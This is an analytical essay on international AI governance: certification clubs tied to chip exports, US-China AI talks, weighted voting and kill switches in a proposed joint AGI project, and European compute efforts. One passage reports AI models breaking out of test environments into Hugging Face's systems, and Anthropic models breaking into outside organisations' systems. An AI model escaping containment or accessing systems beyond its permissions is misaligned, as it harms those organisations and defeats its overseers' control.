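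2. **Put it into national law.** Before training a model, a developer tells its own regulator which data, hardware and procedures it will use. The developer or a third party assesses the risks, and the regulator controls the release. Data centres may not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.
3. **Certify the state.** The IAIO checks that the laws exist and that the government can enforce them.
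4. **Ban imports.** Participating states refuse goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries.
5. **Control inputs.** They also refuse to export advanced chips and models to those countries.
6. **Make enforcement a condition.** After some time, a state that does not apply the trade restrictions loses its own certificate.

The last step addresses the problem that states usually prefer to leave punishment to others. A state that fails to punish loses access to the other members' markets, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would take more political will to launch, and that if a few large markets left, many others could follow. The club would then collapse in the same way as the hypothetical club of four described earlier.

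National regulators would inspect companies, and the IAIO would inspect the regulators. A small state that lacks the experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. Keeping foreign inspectors out of frontier laboratories suits developers (two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft), but it also helps security, because an inspector who checks how a company trains its models could take the method home. Leaks would still be possible, since the IAIO could hardly set a sensible computing threshold without knowing how efficient the best training methods have become. The proposal includes a safeguard copied from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which lets only a few staff see the intelligence that governments share with it.

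A state with perfect laws could still fail an assessment based on outcomes. One proposed model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, assesses whether countries achieve 11 outcomes, and then publishes lists of those with weak systems. Governments would first have to agree on comparable outcomes for AI. A year without a serious accident would be a poor choice of outcome, since it might only reflect luck.

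The IAIO would decide who gets a certificate but leave trade decisions to importing states. Britain likewise acted on its own in 2015, when it stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh after an airliner crashed in Sinai. The IAIO's board would have seats for states with and without advanced AI industries.

The import ban looks like the weakest part. It is harder to enforce than a ban on aircraft, which an airport can turn away, because a customs officer cannot tell whether a chemist used an uncertified model to design a drug. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The export restrictions, which depend on chips, are more practical.

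They cite two successes as encouragement. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold increase in passengers, and 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But aircraft also improved over those 75 years, and the authors concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. The figures show that such bodies can last and that states adopt their rules, but they are weaker evidence that the rules prevent harm.

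### Belfield's inspectors and chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would inspect companies and data centres directly. It would grow out of the government institutes that already test models. These institutes would first share methods and results, while governments agreed on safety standards at summits. The agency would then check whether companies do what they have promised, and later monitor remotely how they use their chips. Visits to the largest data centres would come last. To help protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only a random sample of chips for tampering.

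Under the Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries whose frontier AI regulation the agency had found to meet its standards. The agreement copies Article III of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. A country that fell short of the standards could improve its regulation and qualify later. Belfield expects the chip restriction to work quickly because stockpiled chips soon become outdated.

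| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | National regulators inspect companies; the IAIO assesses each state | The agency monitors companies and data centres, working with national institutes |
| What counts as failure | Missing laws, or a regulator that does not achieve the agreed outcomes | Breaking the agreed safeguards, or refusing to take part |
| Who decides | The IAIO on certificates; each state on its trade | Participating states, drawing on the agency's monitoring |
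| Penalty | Import bans, and possibly a refusal to export chips and models | No large quantities of advanced chips |

To enforce the agreement, members would need to know where the chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on governments being able to check how buyers use chips, detect diversion and stop rented access, but don't provide these abilities. Belfield would therefore start with a registry of advanced chips, for which reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough at first. The last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. Later chips could be roughly located by timing their response to a signal.

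Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments considered smuggling relatively insignificant. Epoch AI's later estimate makes that judgement hard to maintain and the registry more urgent.

A member could also break the agreement openly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that shared export controls are difficult to protect against a country that later decides to ignore them. The country most likely to do so is the United States, which already licenses H200 sales to China without requiring any certified safety regulation there. Large Gulf importers negotiated their own terms with Washington, although Belfield had expected them to resent losing access because of weak regulation.

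The United States might also not pass. It relies mostly on voluntary testing, so a club that required binding national rules would have to fail its main supplier or exempt it. The NPT has a similar exemption, requiring international inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. Those states have complained about it ever since, and members of an AI club would have a similar complaint if their access to chips depended on a test from which the United States was exempt.

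### What governments have agreed so far

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) ranks monitoring methods from self-reporting by states, through outside reviews of each jurisdiction, to inspections of data centres. Existing agreements on frontier AI mostly rely on the less intrusive methods.

The Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency, produced a shared but voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, including testing models before release and publishing their limitations. Since 2025, the OECD has collected companies' own reports on how they follow the code, but no inspector checks the reports.

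The main forum for tests began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare methods and run joint tests, but none has to accept another's results. Canada, France and Kenya are not on the lists of Pax Silica members, so the network could not simply become that coalition's testing body.

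Belfield hoped that such cooperation would gradually become common rules, because a testing method becomes a standard once several regulators adopt it. The British and American institutes seemed best placed to start. In 2024 they agreed to test at least one publicly accessible model together and to explore exchanging staff. But in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold unreleased models from Britain's institute, though it reportedly soon reversed the request. Mutual recognition of test results can hardly work if the institute running the tests may lose access to the next model.

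The European Union has gone furthest towards enforceable rules. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. These duties also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell there. The EU is therefore using market access as an incentive, as Trager and colleagues recommend, but it regulates individual models without certifying the countries they come from.

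Even the compute thresholds differ. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would need a licence under the example in Trager's proposal and would be subject to the EU's duties, but it would be below 10^26, the level Belfield saw emerging as a standard. Governments could settle on one number fairly easily if they agreed on what should happen to models above it.

They do not agree on that. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term). American companies can still follow common tests voluntarily, and the administration has accepted early access to Anthropic's models for its own evaluators. But a voluntary test cannot stop a release, and Amodei asks governments to adopt the power to do so.

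The June 2026 Joint Statement from the Pax Silica summit mostly hinders common safety rules. It forbids nothing, but the US government could cite the statement's support for growth-promoting regulation against a government that held back a dangerous model. The larger problem is that Trager and colleagues and Belfield would make access to chips depend on safety regulation, whereas the statement supports wider access to computing power and models without that condition. If signatories can get access without testing rules, they have less reason to adopt them.

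The statement could help a little by bringing together officials who might later discuss tests. The State Department's proposed working group on AI security and resilience would be a natural place for those discussions, but it would work alongside the pro-innovation group that several European governments distrust.

### Dangers that begin outside the club

Ryan objects that even good rules inside a coalition do not address every danger. A pathogen designed with a model's help would infect people regardless of their government's alliances, and an AI system that escaped control would threaten members and non-members alike. He argues that a closed coalition cannot verify what happens where the risks are, and that it lacks legitimacy because it expects others to comply with rules they had no part in writing.

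Suppose, as an invented example, that developers inside the club have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and developers outside it independently have the same chance. The combined risk is just under 4%. If the club's rules halve its members' risk, the combined risk falls to about 3%. But if the rules also slow members down, and outsiders cut corners to overtake them until their own risk reaches 3%, the combined risk returns to almost 4%.

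Ryan's two complaints concern different countries. The United States and China dominate frontier training, so a club that includes the United States mainly lacks information about China's laboratories. Adding Brazil or Indonesia would do little to change that, but it would help the club notice misuse, because someone with a downloaded model can plan an attack from almost anywhere.

The complaint about legitimacy applies to far more countries. Ryan notes that Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits, although many developing countries have little spare hospital capacity and weak defences against cyberattack. He wants the most exposed states to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. He also wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, drawing on experience from arms control. A body broader than any single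 coalition would, in his proposal, certify dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

A body with that power would need authority over American companies, which Washington shows no sign of granting. Trager and colleagues accept that a smaller club would have less legitimacy and that outsiders would comply less, but its members could agree sooner and would share sensitive information more readily. They suggest that a small group might start out intending to expand. The group could also make a broad agreement easier to reach, because a state that blocked the talks would know that the others could go ahead without it.

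The FATF is a good example of expansion. The G7 founded it in 1989, China joined in 2007, and most of the world's governments now apply its recommendations, although relatively few are full members. The first members wrote the rules, and many countries adopted them later because weak controls could make it harder to deal with foreign banks. So a small group can spread its rules, but the example does not address Ryan's point about who gets to write them.

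Broad talks can also be quick. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month in 1944. The Soviet Union did not attend and joined ICAO only in 1970, so even this broad agreement began without its leading member's main rival.

One set of standards could apply to all countries, and a stricter set among aligned states. For AI, every country might report serious incidents, while only close partners exchange secret test results.

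### The nuclear treaty and the biological one

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, supports Ryan on membership, since nearly every state has joined and it was meant for rivals from the start. It also supports starting small, because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the text before other governments negotiated changes. But those two countries were rivals, so the NPT is a poor precedent for a coalition that leaves its rival out. The IAEA also grew gradually. Belfield recalls that its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its model agreement on inspections came more than a decade after its founding in 1957.

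Broad membership in the NPT did not guarantee that inspectors would find violations. Iraq was a member and accepted inspections, yet it hid nuclear sites that became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then began to use intelligence from national governments. A universal body may thus rely on a few well-informed states for some of its information, and a club could supply such information.

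The Biological Weapons Convention has broad membership but no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Governments spent years negotiating a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Ryan raises this case as the serious counter-argument to his own position, but concludes that governments should begin work on verification early because it is hard.

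That is reasonable, but the collapse is also a warning for a club of democracies, because the state that rejected the protocol was the most powerful democracy in the talks. In the 1990s its pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against the protocol for fear of losing trade secrets, and AI companies have similar secrets to protect. A smaller group of democracies would have faced the same objection from the same government. The leading state's consent probably mattered more than the number of countries in the talks.

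AI training should be easier to inspect than work on biological weapons because it needs large, expensive data centres, while a small laboratory can grow a pathogen. This advantage ends once a developer publishes a model's weights, since inspectors cannot monitor everyone who downloads them.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

If China is the main gap in what a democratic club can see, a direct solution is to include China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition with the United States and China as the first two members of its Executive Council. The coalition would aim to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades.

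The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. At the upper limit, Trager's example would require only a licence. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about four times as much computing as that limit, so no developer could train a new model with that much computing. Any group of more than 16 H100 equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. Under the November 2026 US rule on rented computing power, restrictions on data centres that serve Chinese customers start at about 47 times that amount.

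The two governments would not have to trust each other, because they would track new chips from the factory, use intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find existing ones, and send inspectors to check whether operators were training new models or running old ones. Other states that joined would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

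The case for this plan depends on how dangerous frontier AI is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while a joint pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up. But they admit that the agreement would give up the American lead, delay useful AI and risk leaking sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not exist. A government that worries more about falling behind China than about losing control of AI would refuse the agreement.

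The plan also only partly answers Ryan's objection. Inspectors would have access to the places where companies train frontier models, but two governments would initially decide for everyone else. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would widen the founding group slightly to include every country that hosts advanced chipmaking. Signatories would get technical support, and their export controls would limit outsiders' access to the best hardware. This would keep the incentives of a club while including the main rival from the start.

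### The US-China talks after Shenzhen

Official talks between the United States and China are far more modest. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal left out chip export controls. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two governments agreed later that week on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

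On 10 November Bessent said the U.S.-China dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). That could eventually lead to common tests. But shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the alert system was still not operating (VOA (2026)). Neither side had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

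Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

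Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement is still notable because Trump has argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. So far the result is a shared intention with less detail than the G7's voluntary code.

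### Can restrictions and cooperation coexist?

The US rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit. Bessent defended the tighter restrictions and praised the military agreement in an interview the next day, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He saw no conflict between the two, and argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing had objected to exclusive groupings after the San Francisco Declaration a few days earlier, but it did not cancel the summit.

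During the Cold War, CoCom restricted Western sales to the Soviet bloc while the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications line, negotiated the NPT and limited their nuclear missiles. A government can evidently withhold technology from a rival and still cooperate with it to avoid a disaster that would hurt both.

Cooperation gets harder the more it requires each side to reveal. An alert about a dangerous model may reveal little beyond the incident itself. Sharing test methods reveals something about what each government fears and what its models can do. An agreement to limit training would require China to declare its chips, including smuggled ones. Export restrictions would directly obstruct this verification, because declaring smuggled chips would expose China's suppliers to American prosecutors unless Washington promised not to use the declarations against them.

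Keeping chips out of the talks makes a first agreement easier, because the two sides don't have to settle their hardest dispute. But it also removes the reward that Belfield's plan depends on. One of his arguments for the Secure Chips Agreement is that it would give China a way to loosen the restrictions by accepting verified safeguards. If chips are never negotiable, Washington has to find something else to offer in return for inspections.

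Negotiating over these restrictions would create a problem with allies. The Netherlands and Japan could learn that Washington had traded away restrictions that had cost their own companies sales. A club could reduce that risk by requiring members to consult each other before any such bargain. Members would also need to hear about incidents, since a dangerous Chinese model could reach Tokyo as quickly as Washington. Pax Silica does not oblige the United States to pass on a warning from Beijing.

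## Joint development and the division of votes

Joint development is the deepest form of openness among a club's members. If they built their most capable models together, Japan would not depend on the United States for a warning, because Japanese officials would see the test results themselves. Members would share the cost of training a frontier model, and they would have to agree on who holds the weights, who may use the model and who decides when to release it. No group of governments has done this yet. Some proposals center the project on the United States, and others exclude the country.

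### An Intelsat for AI

The most detailed plan that includes the United States is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research group Forethought. Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. It models the project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964, in which the American share was initially more than half.

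The project would have nine founders. Five are the partners in the Five Eyes intelligence arrangement (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), which already have experience sharing secrets. The other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder despite its chip factories, because Forethought wants to make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could buy in later, as could other countries and very large companies.

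The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they could otherwise manage. Forethought wants a lead big enough for the project to slow down, or stop for a few months, when the technology becomes dangerous.

That lead depends on a ban on frontier training elsewhere. Under the draft treaty, nobody in a member state could train a model using more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved and could check that the model would not gain the ability to automate much AI research. The limit is 100 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would not affect most of the industry, but the leading companies could no longer do frontier work independently.

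A country outside the project would be in good standing if it verifiably stayed below the training limit and did not attack members. It would get cheap but restricted access to models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other outsiders would lose all AI-related trade.

This design pays states that stay out of the club as long as they do not compete, whereas most club designs make staying out as unattractive as possible. The payment might discourage some states from buying equity, but Forethought accepts that because it is more concerned about an outsider stealing weights or cutting corners to catch up. Countries in good standing would share only 10% of the equity, half of it equally and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, the equal half would give each less than 0.03% of the profits,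 so access and trade would matter far more to most of them.

### What 52% of the votes can do

Countries would vote according to their share of the project's equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to states and companies, but companies would get no votes.

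Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The table assumes that each percentage point carries one vote and that the eight smaller founders split their 15 votes equally, giving each just under 1.9.

| Who agrees | Votes | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
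| United States alone | 52 | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4 | 6 | Passes | Fails, 5.3 votes short |
| The same six, plus other states with 6 votes | 67.4 | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| All nine founders | 67 | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48 | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone except four smaller founders | 92.5 | 5 | Passes | Fails |

The United States needs about 14.7 more votes and the support of five other founders to pass a major decision, but it can block any decision alone. On ordinary matters, the smaller founders' votes never change the result, whether they hold 15 votes in total or 40.

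On major decisions, any four of the smaller founders can block the United States, although they hold only 7.5 votes. Their protection comes almost entirely from the count of founders, not from their equity. Major decisions include choosing the developer, limiting what values the model may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights, excluding an applicant, judging whether a country is in good standing, and enforcing the agreement.

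A veto helps members when inaction is safe, but not when they need the group to act. New Zealand, Canada, Germany and Japan could together block the release of an untested model. They could not punish the United States for breaking the rules, because enforcement is a major decision and the United States can block it. Approval of training runs outside the project is not on the list of major decisions. On a literal reading, the United States could therefore use its ordinary majority to let an American company exceed the limit and refuse a Japanese company the same permission.

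Companies' shares, which carry no votes, create another gap. If companies buy 22 of the 23 points on sale and the project counts only voting shares, the United States has 52 of 78 votes, exactly two-thirds. Its share would be even higher before the project sold any of the 23 points. In either case, only the count of founders would restrain Washington on major decisions, and the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note omits that condition. This may be an oversight in a working note, but a small state should insist that the treaty include it.

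### Kill switches and split keys

Voting rules restrain the United States only if it obeys them. Half of the project's data centres would be on American soil, and a president who wanted sole control could send in troops. Forethought therefore adds two physical safeguards.

The leaders of all the founding states would have switches to shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a piece of the key. Forethought suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, in which the key is a point on a curve. Each founder would hold one of nine other points on the curve, and any six of these would be enough to work out the curve and recover the key. Five founders together would learn nothing about the key.

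The split key would be most useful against the theft of stored weights. A model has to be decrypted before it can run, so a government that seized a working data centre might still obtain the weights unless the chips protected them. A hacker who wanted to stop the project could target any of the nine governments' switches, and a single founder could use its switch to extract concessions from the rest.

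*An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition from Forethought, concedes in a footnote that the United States could plausibly refuse the switches. It offers a weaker version, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would limit the damage one government could do, but a founder with 2% of the chips could make only a weak threat.

Intelsat's members renegotiated their first arrangement after several years, and Forethought's treaty would also be temporary. Permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But AGI could make the United States so powerful that it no longer needed its partners, which satellites did not do. The smaller founders would then be negotiating the permanent terms when they had the least to offer.

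### Belfield's partnership

Belfield would give the allies less formal power. Besides the agreement that would tie chip exports to safety regulation, Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. It borrows from the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies that pay more get more technology and earlier deliveries.

| | Forethought | Belfield |
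|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Equity, with 52% for the United States | Joint investment by governments and companies, without fixed shares |
| Control | Weighted votes, plus a count of founders for major decisions | Washington decides; the project informs or consults allies and companies |
| Data centres | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | In the United States, under its security agencies |
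| Weights | Encrypted, with a piece of the key for each founder | Held centrally, perhaps with secure copies for licensed bodies in member states |
| Other developers | No training above the limit without approval | Free to train, but the newest chips go to the project first |
| Protection for small members | Veto by four founders; kill switches | Complaint and withdrawal |

Belfield considers three ways to make decisions: by consensus, with one vote per state, or with votes weighted by contribution. He expects the United States to reject all three because it could be outvoted or the project could deadlock. He thinks the allies would still have some influence because the project would need their money and supply chains, and they could leave.

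The leading state can also expel a partner. In 2019 the United States removed Türkiye from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkish firms made parts for the aircraft. An ally that left an AI partnership would similarly lose access to the chips it had helped to buy, because they would be in an American data centre.

The partnership would begin with one pilot model. If it went well, members would pay for a larger cluster every year or two and eventually bring in private projects. They could stop after any stage, so they would risk less than with a treaty that bans outside training from the start. Member states could use the model over the internet or, with enough security, through companies or agencies licensed to hold the weights. Licensed copies would give allies a service that the United States could not switch off immediately, but each copy would be another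 target for thieves.

Belfield keeps the main cluster in one country partly for that reason. He uses a security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which level three should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level five should stop the most capable states. No AI company had reached level three when he wrote in 2024. Higher levels would mean intrusive vetting, travel restrictions and work in sealed, windowless rooms, which would slow research and drive some staff away.

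The history of the atomic bomb supports the fears of both sides. Klaus Fuchs, who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen, but several Americans also spied for the Soviets. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the project, but the United States denied them the bomb after the war.

Joint projects also concentrate power. Belfield acknowledges that his partnership could reduce the number of frontier developers from about four to one, leaving less room for competing ideas. He argues that rising costs already concentrate the industry, and that several governments acting together would find it harder than one would to prepare a surprise attack or abuse the technology in secret. The second argument is more convincing if all members see the same evidence than if the US government decides what to tell the others.

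### Would the leading state agree to share?

Both plans offer the United States help paying for development. Belfield estimated that training runs could cost $10 billion to $100 billion each within a decade, and the clusters about ten times as much, which few companies could afford. So far American companies have kept raising the money. On 2 December 2026, Google announced a $17 billion data-centre complex, according to a headline carried by UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026). As long as private investors pay, Washington has little financial reason to give up votes.

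Allies' role in the supply chain is a better reason. They could promise to give the project the first chips from each new generation and to make more chipmaking machines. They could also threaten to withhold machines, close their markets or sell to China. Forethought admits that many such threats are far from likely today. Washington is also trying to secure allied cooperation on equipment through the MATCH bill, which gives allies no say in American AI development.

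How much the United States would concede depends on what its leaders expect from AI. Forethought thinks cost-sharing would be the main attraction if they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did. If they expect AI to start improving itself very quickly, they should be willing to concede far more to secure their supply, and the allies' threats become more believable. But expecting that much power would also give them more reason to keep it to themselves.

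Forethought only tentatively calls the project desirable, and the author expresses growing doubts in a footnote. The author now gives more weight to the possibilities that AI research will accelerate less sharply and that companies will make their systems safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

One of Forethought's suggestions is that the other democracies form a coalition, which would not need American consent, and then negotiate with the United States as a group. If the negotiations failed, they could build their own models. The precedent is Airbus, which European countries set up partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners and which now has most of the market. Belfield considers a project without the United States a distant second best. He doubts that Japan and South Korea would risk it while they depend on American defence against China.

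### Clubs without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025 by researchers from Oxford and elsewhere, treats a joint development project as the preferred option for middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers". These countries have researchers, data and some compute, but none can keep up with the frontier alone.

The argument starts from a dilemma. A country that relies on American or Chinese models risks the supplier cutting it off, copying its data or keeping the best versions for itself, but a country that avoids those models falls behind economically and militarily. *Access is Not Safety*, written by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey in August 2026, makes the same case for Sweden. By then, the June cut-off had made the risk of losing access concrete. Both belong to a working group at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which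 studies nuclear disarmament. Their paper is not independent support for the blueprint, since Hatz co-wrote the blueprint and Andersson Lipcsey commented on a draft of it.

It would be cheaper to use models with published weights, or to copy each advance a few months later. The blueprint says this may be good enough for many businesses, but not for defence or critical infrastructure. Licences may forbid military use, and governments in frontier states may stop developers from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough. Such a ban is a forecast, however, and if Chinese developers keep publishing strong models, a middle power can save most of the cost of developing its own.

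Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also argue that a partnership would give its members a say in how models are trained and contained. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three cases in which its own models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Even a customer with perfect access to those models would have had no say in how the companies trained or contained them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not automatically be safer, because one that was trying to catch up could be tempted to skip tests, as a private company might.

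Neither text gives a voting rule. The blueprint recommends that member states supervise the project but leave its managers considerable freedom, and that a few core facilities bring researchers together in the same place. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive licences in proportion to their contributions. With no member as dominant as the United States, no government could decide everything alone, but any large contributor could delay the project by withholding its money.

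### Could the members reach the frontier?

For October 2025, the blueprint counts 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in known clusters in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. The count misses many clusters, so the ratios matter more than the totals. By this measure, the United States had nearly 14 times as much compute as the other six G7 countries combined. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe's operational AI compute at about a tenth of the American total and expect a large gap to persist through 2030.

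If five American developers shared their country's compute equally, each would have twice as much as all of Europe. A group that extended beyond Europe would have more. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 18% of recently delivered compute was outside the United States and China, slightly more than each of the five developers would have. But American companies own much of it, and nearly all the rest already has other users.

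The cost of a single model is a much smaller obstacle. The blueprint projects the following hardware and training costs for the leading developer, in billions of dollars.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Largest compute cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

A few rich countries could afford these sums, even in 2028. But the table covers only the cost of one run and one cluster, and a developer that wants to stay at the frontier must pay for several of each, as well as for failed experiments. The projections may also be too low. Google's new complex will cost about three times the 2026 figure for a cluster, though a complex can contain more than one cluster.

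The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era* reported in February 2025 that four American companies would invest nearly $320 billion in AI that year. The EU's plan for shared AI computing centres, announced the same month, had €20 billion for about 100,000 advanced chips. That is about 7% of the four companies' investment for the year, and the large European centres are expected only by 2027, according to the blueprint.

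The cost of the largest training run is projected to grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, so a partnership that spends a year negotiating its budget would need more than twice as much money to enter at the same level. If it can afford a fifth of what the leader spends on a run, it would reach the leader's present spending in about 22 months, provided its own budget grows at the same rate. Its models might lag by less than that, since hardware improves and researchers learn from published methods.

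It is also uncertain whether members could pool chips across borders. In distributed training, data centres in different places work on the same model and exchange their results. This would let Sweden contribute low-carbon electricity and another member contribute chips. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that nobody has yet shown that the newest techniques work at the scale of the largest models. Each additional site would need protection against theft.

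The blueprint is more optimistic about talent. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That figure includes a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California, so it does not measure how many would move. The blueprint argues that good salaries, large computers and a responsible mission would attract them, and points to Meta's difficulties as evidence that money and chips are not enough without leading researchers.

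On these figures, a well-funded partnership could probably build a model that would have been at the frontier a year or two earlier. To stay at the frontier, it would need far more money than its governments have offered, or a research breakthrough that made scale matter less. In the hope of such a breakthrough, the blueprint recommends focusing on promising methods that do not require matching American spending. It also argues that a partnership would be worthwhile even if it fell short, because it would leave behind skills, data and infrastructure.

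The usefulness of a slower model would depend on the task. A hospital could fall back on it during another cut-off, but it would serve a cybersecurity agency less well, since attackers might have better tools. The partnership would also still need American chips, according to a note in the blueprint, so Washington could hold it back without restricting access to any model.

### What Europe is building

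European governments had begun smaller projects before the end of 2026. In the spring, Germany opened a €125 million contest for new frontier laboratories, with up to €15.5 million each for a maximum of three teams in the final round. Officials acknowledged that this was too little to compete directly with American and Chinese developers, according to Calea Europeană's *Germania lansează o competiție de 125 milioane de euro*. A week after the June cut-off, German and French research institutes agreed on a joint AI centre intended to make the EU more independent (Deutschlandfunk's *Vivatech* (2026)).

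The largest announcement came at a summit in Paris on 2 December, chaired by French President Emmanuel Macron and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten. Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens presented themselves as the Tech Creators Coalition. Mistral, the French AI model developer, and ASML plan computing capacity in Europe to train and run advanced models. Several of the firms also want a chip design centre for cars, aircraft and robots, with first designs by 2028.

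The companies estimate that their projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy between 2030 and 2035. The French presidency did not explain the calculation, and the declaration contains no funding amounts, as InfoCom's *Κοινή διακήρυξη οκτώ ευρωπαϊκών εταιρειών για τη βιομηχανική AI* (2026) points out. Macron acknowledged that budgets and timetables were still undecided, according to UNN, citing Bloomberg. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

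ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025, becoming its largest shareholder, and added €400 million in September 2026 to keep a stake of about 11% (IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026)). This links Europe's most important equipment maker to one of its few developers of large models, across a national border and without a treaty. But as a commercial investment, it gives the Dutch government no vote at Mistral and no guaranteed access to its models, and ASML cannot run the company alone with an 11% stake. ASML's €1.7 billion is also only about a tenth of the price of Google's new complex.

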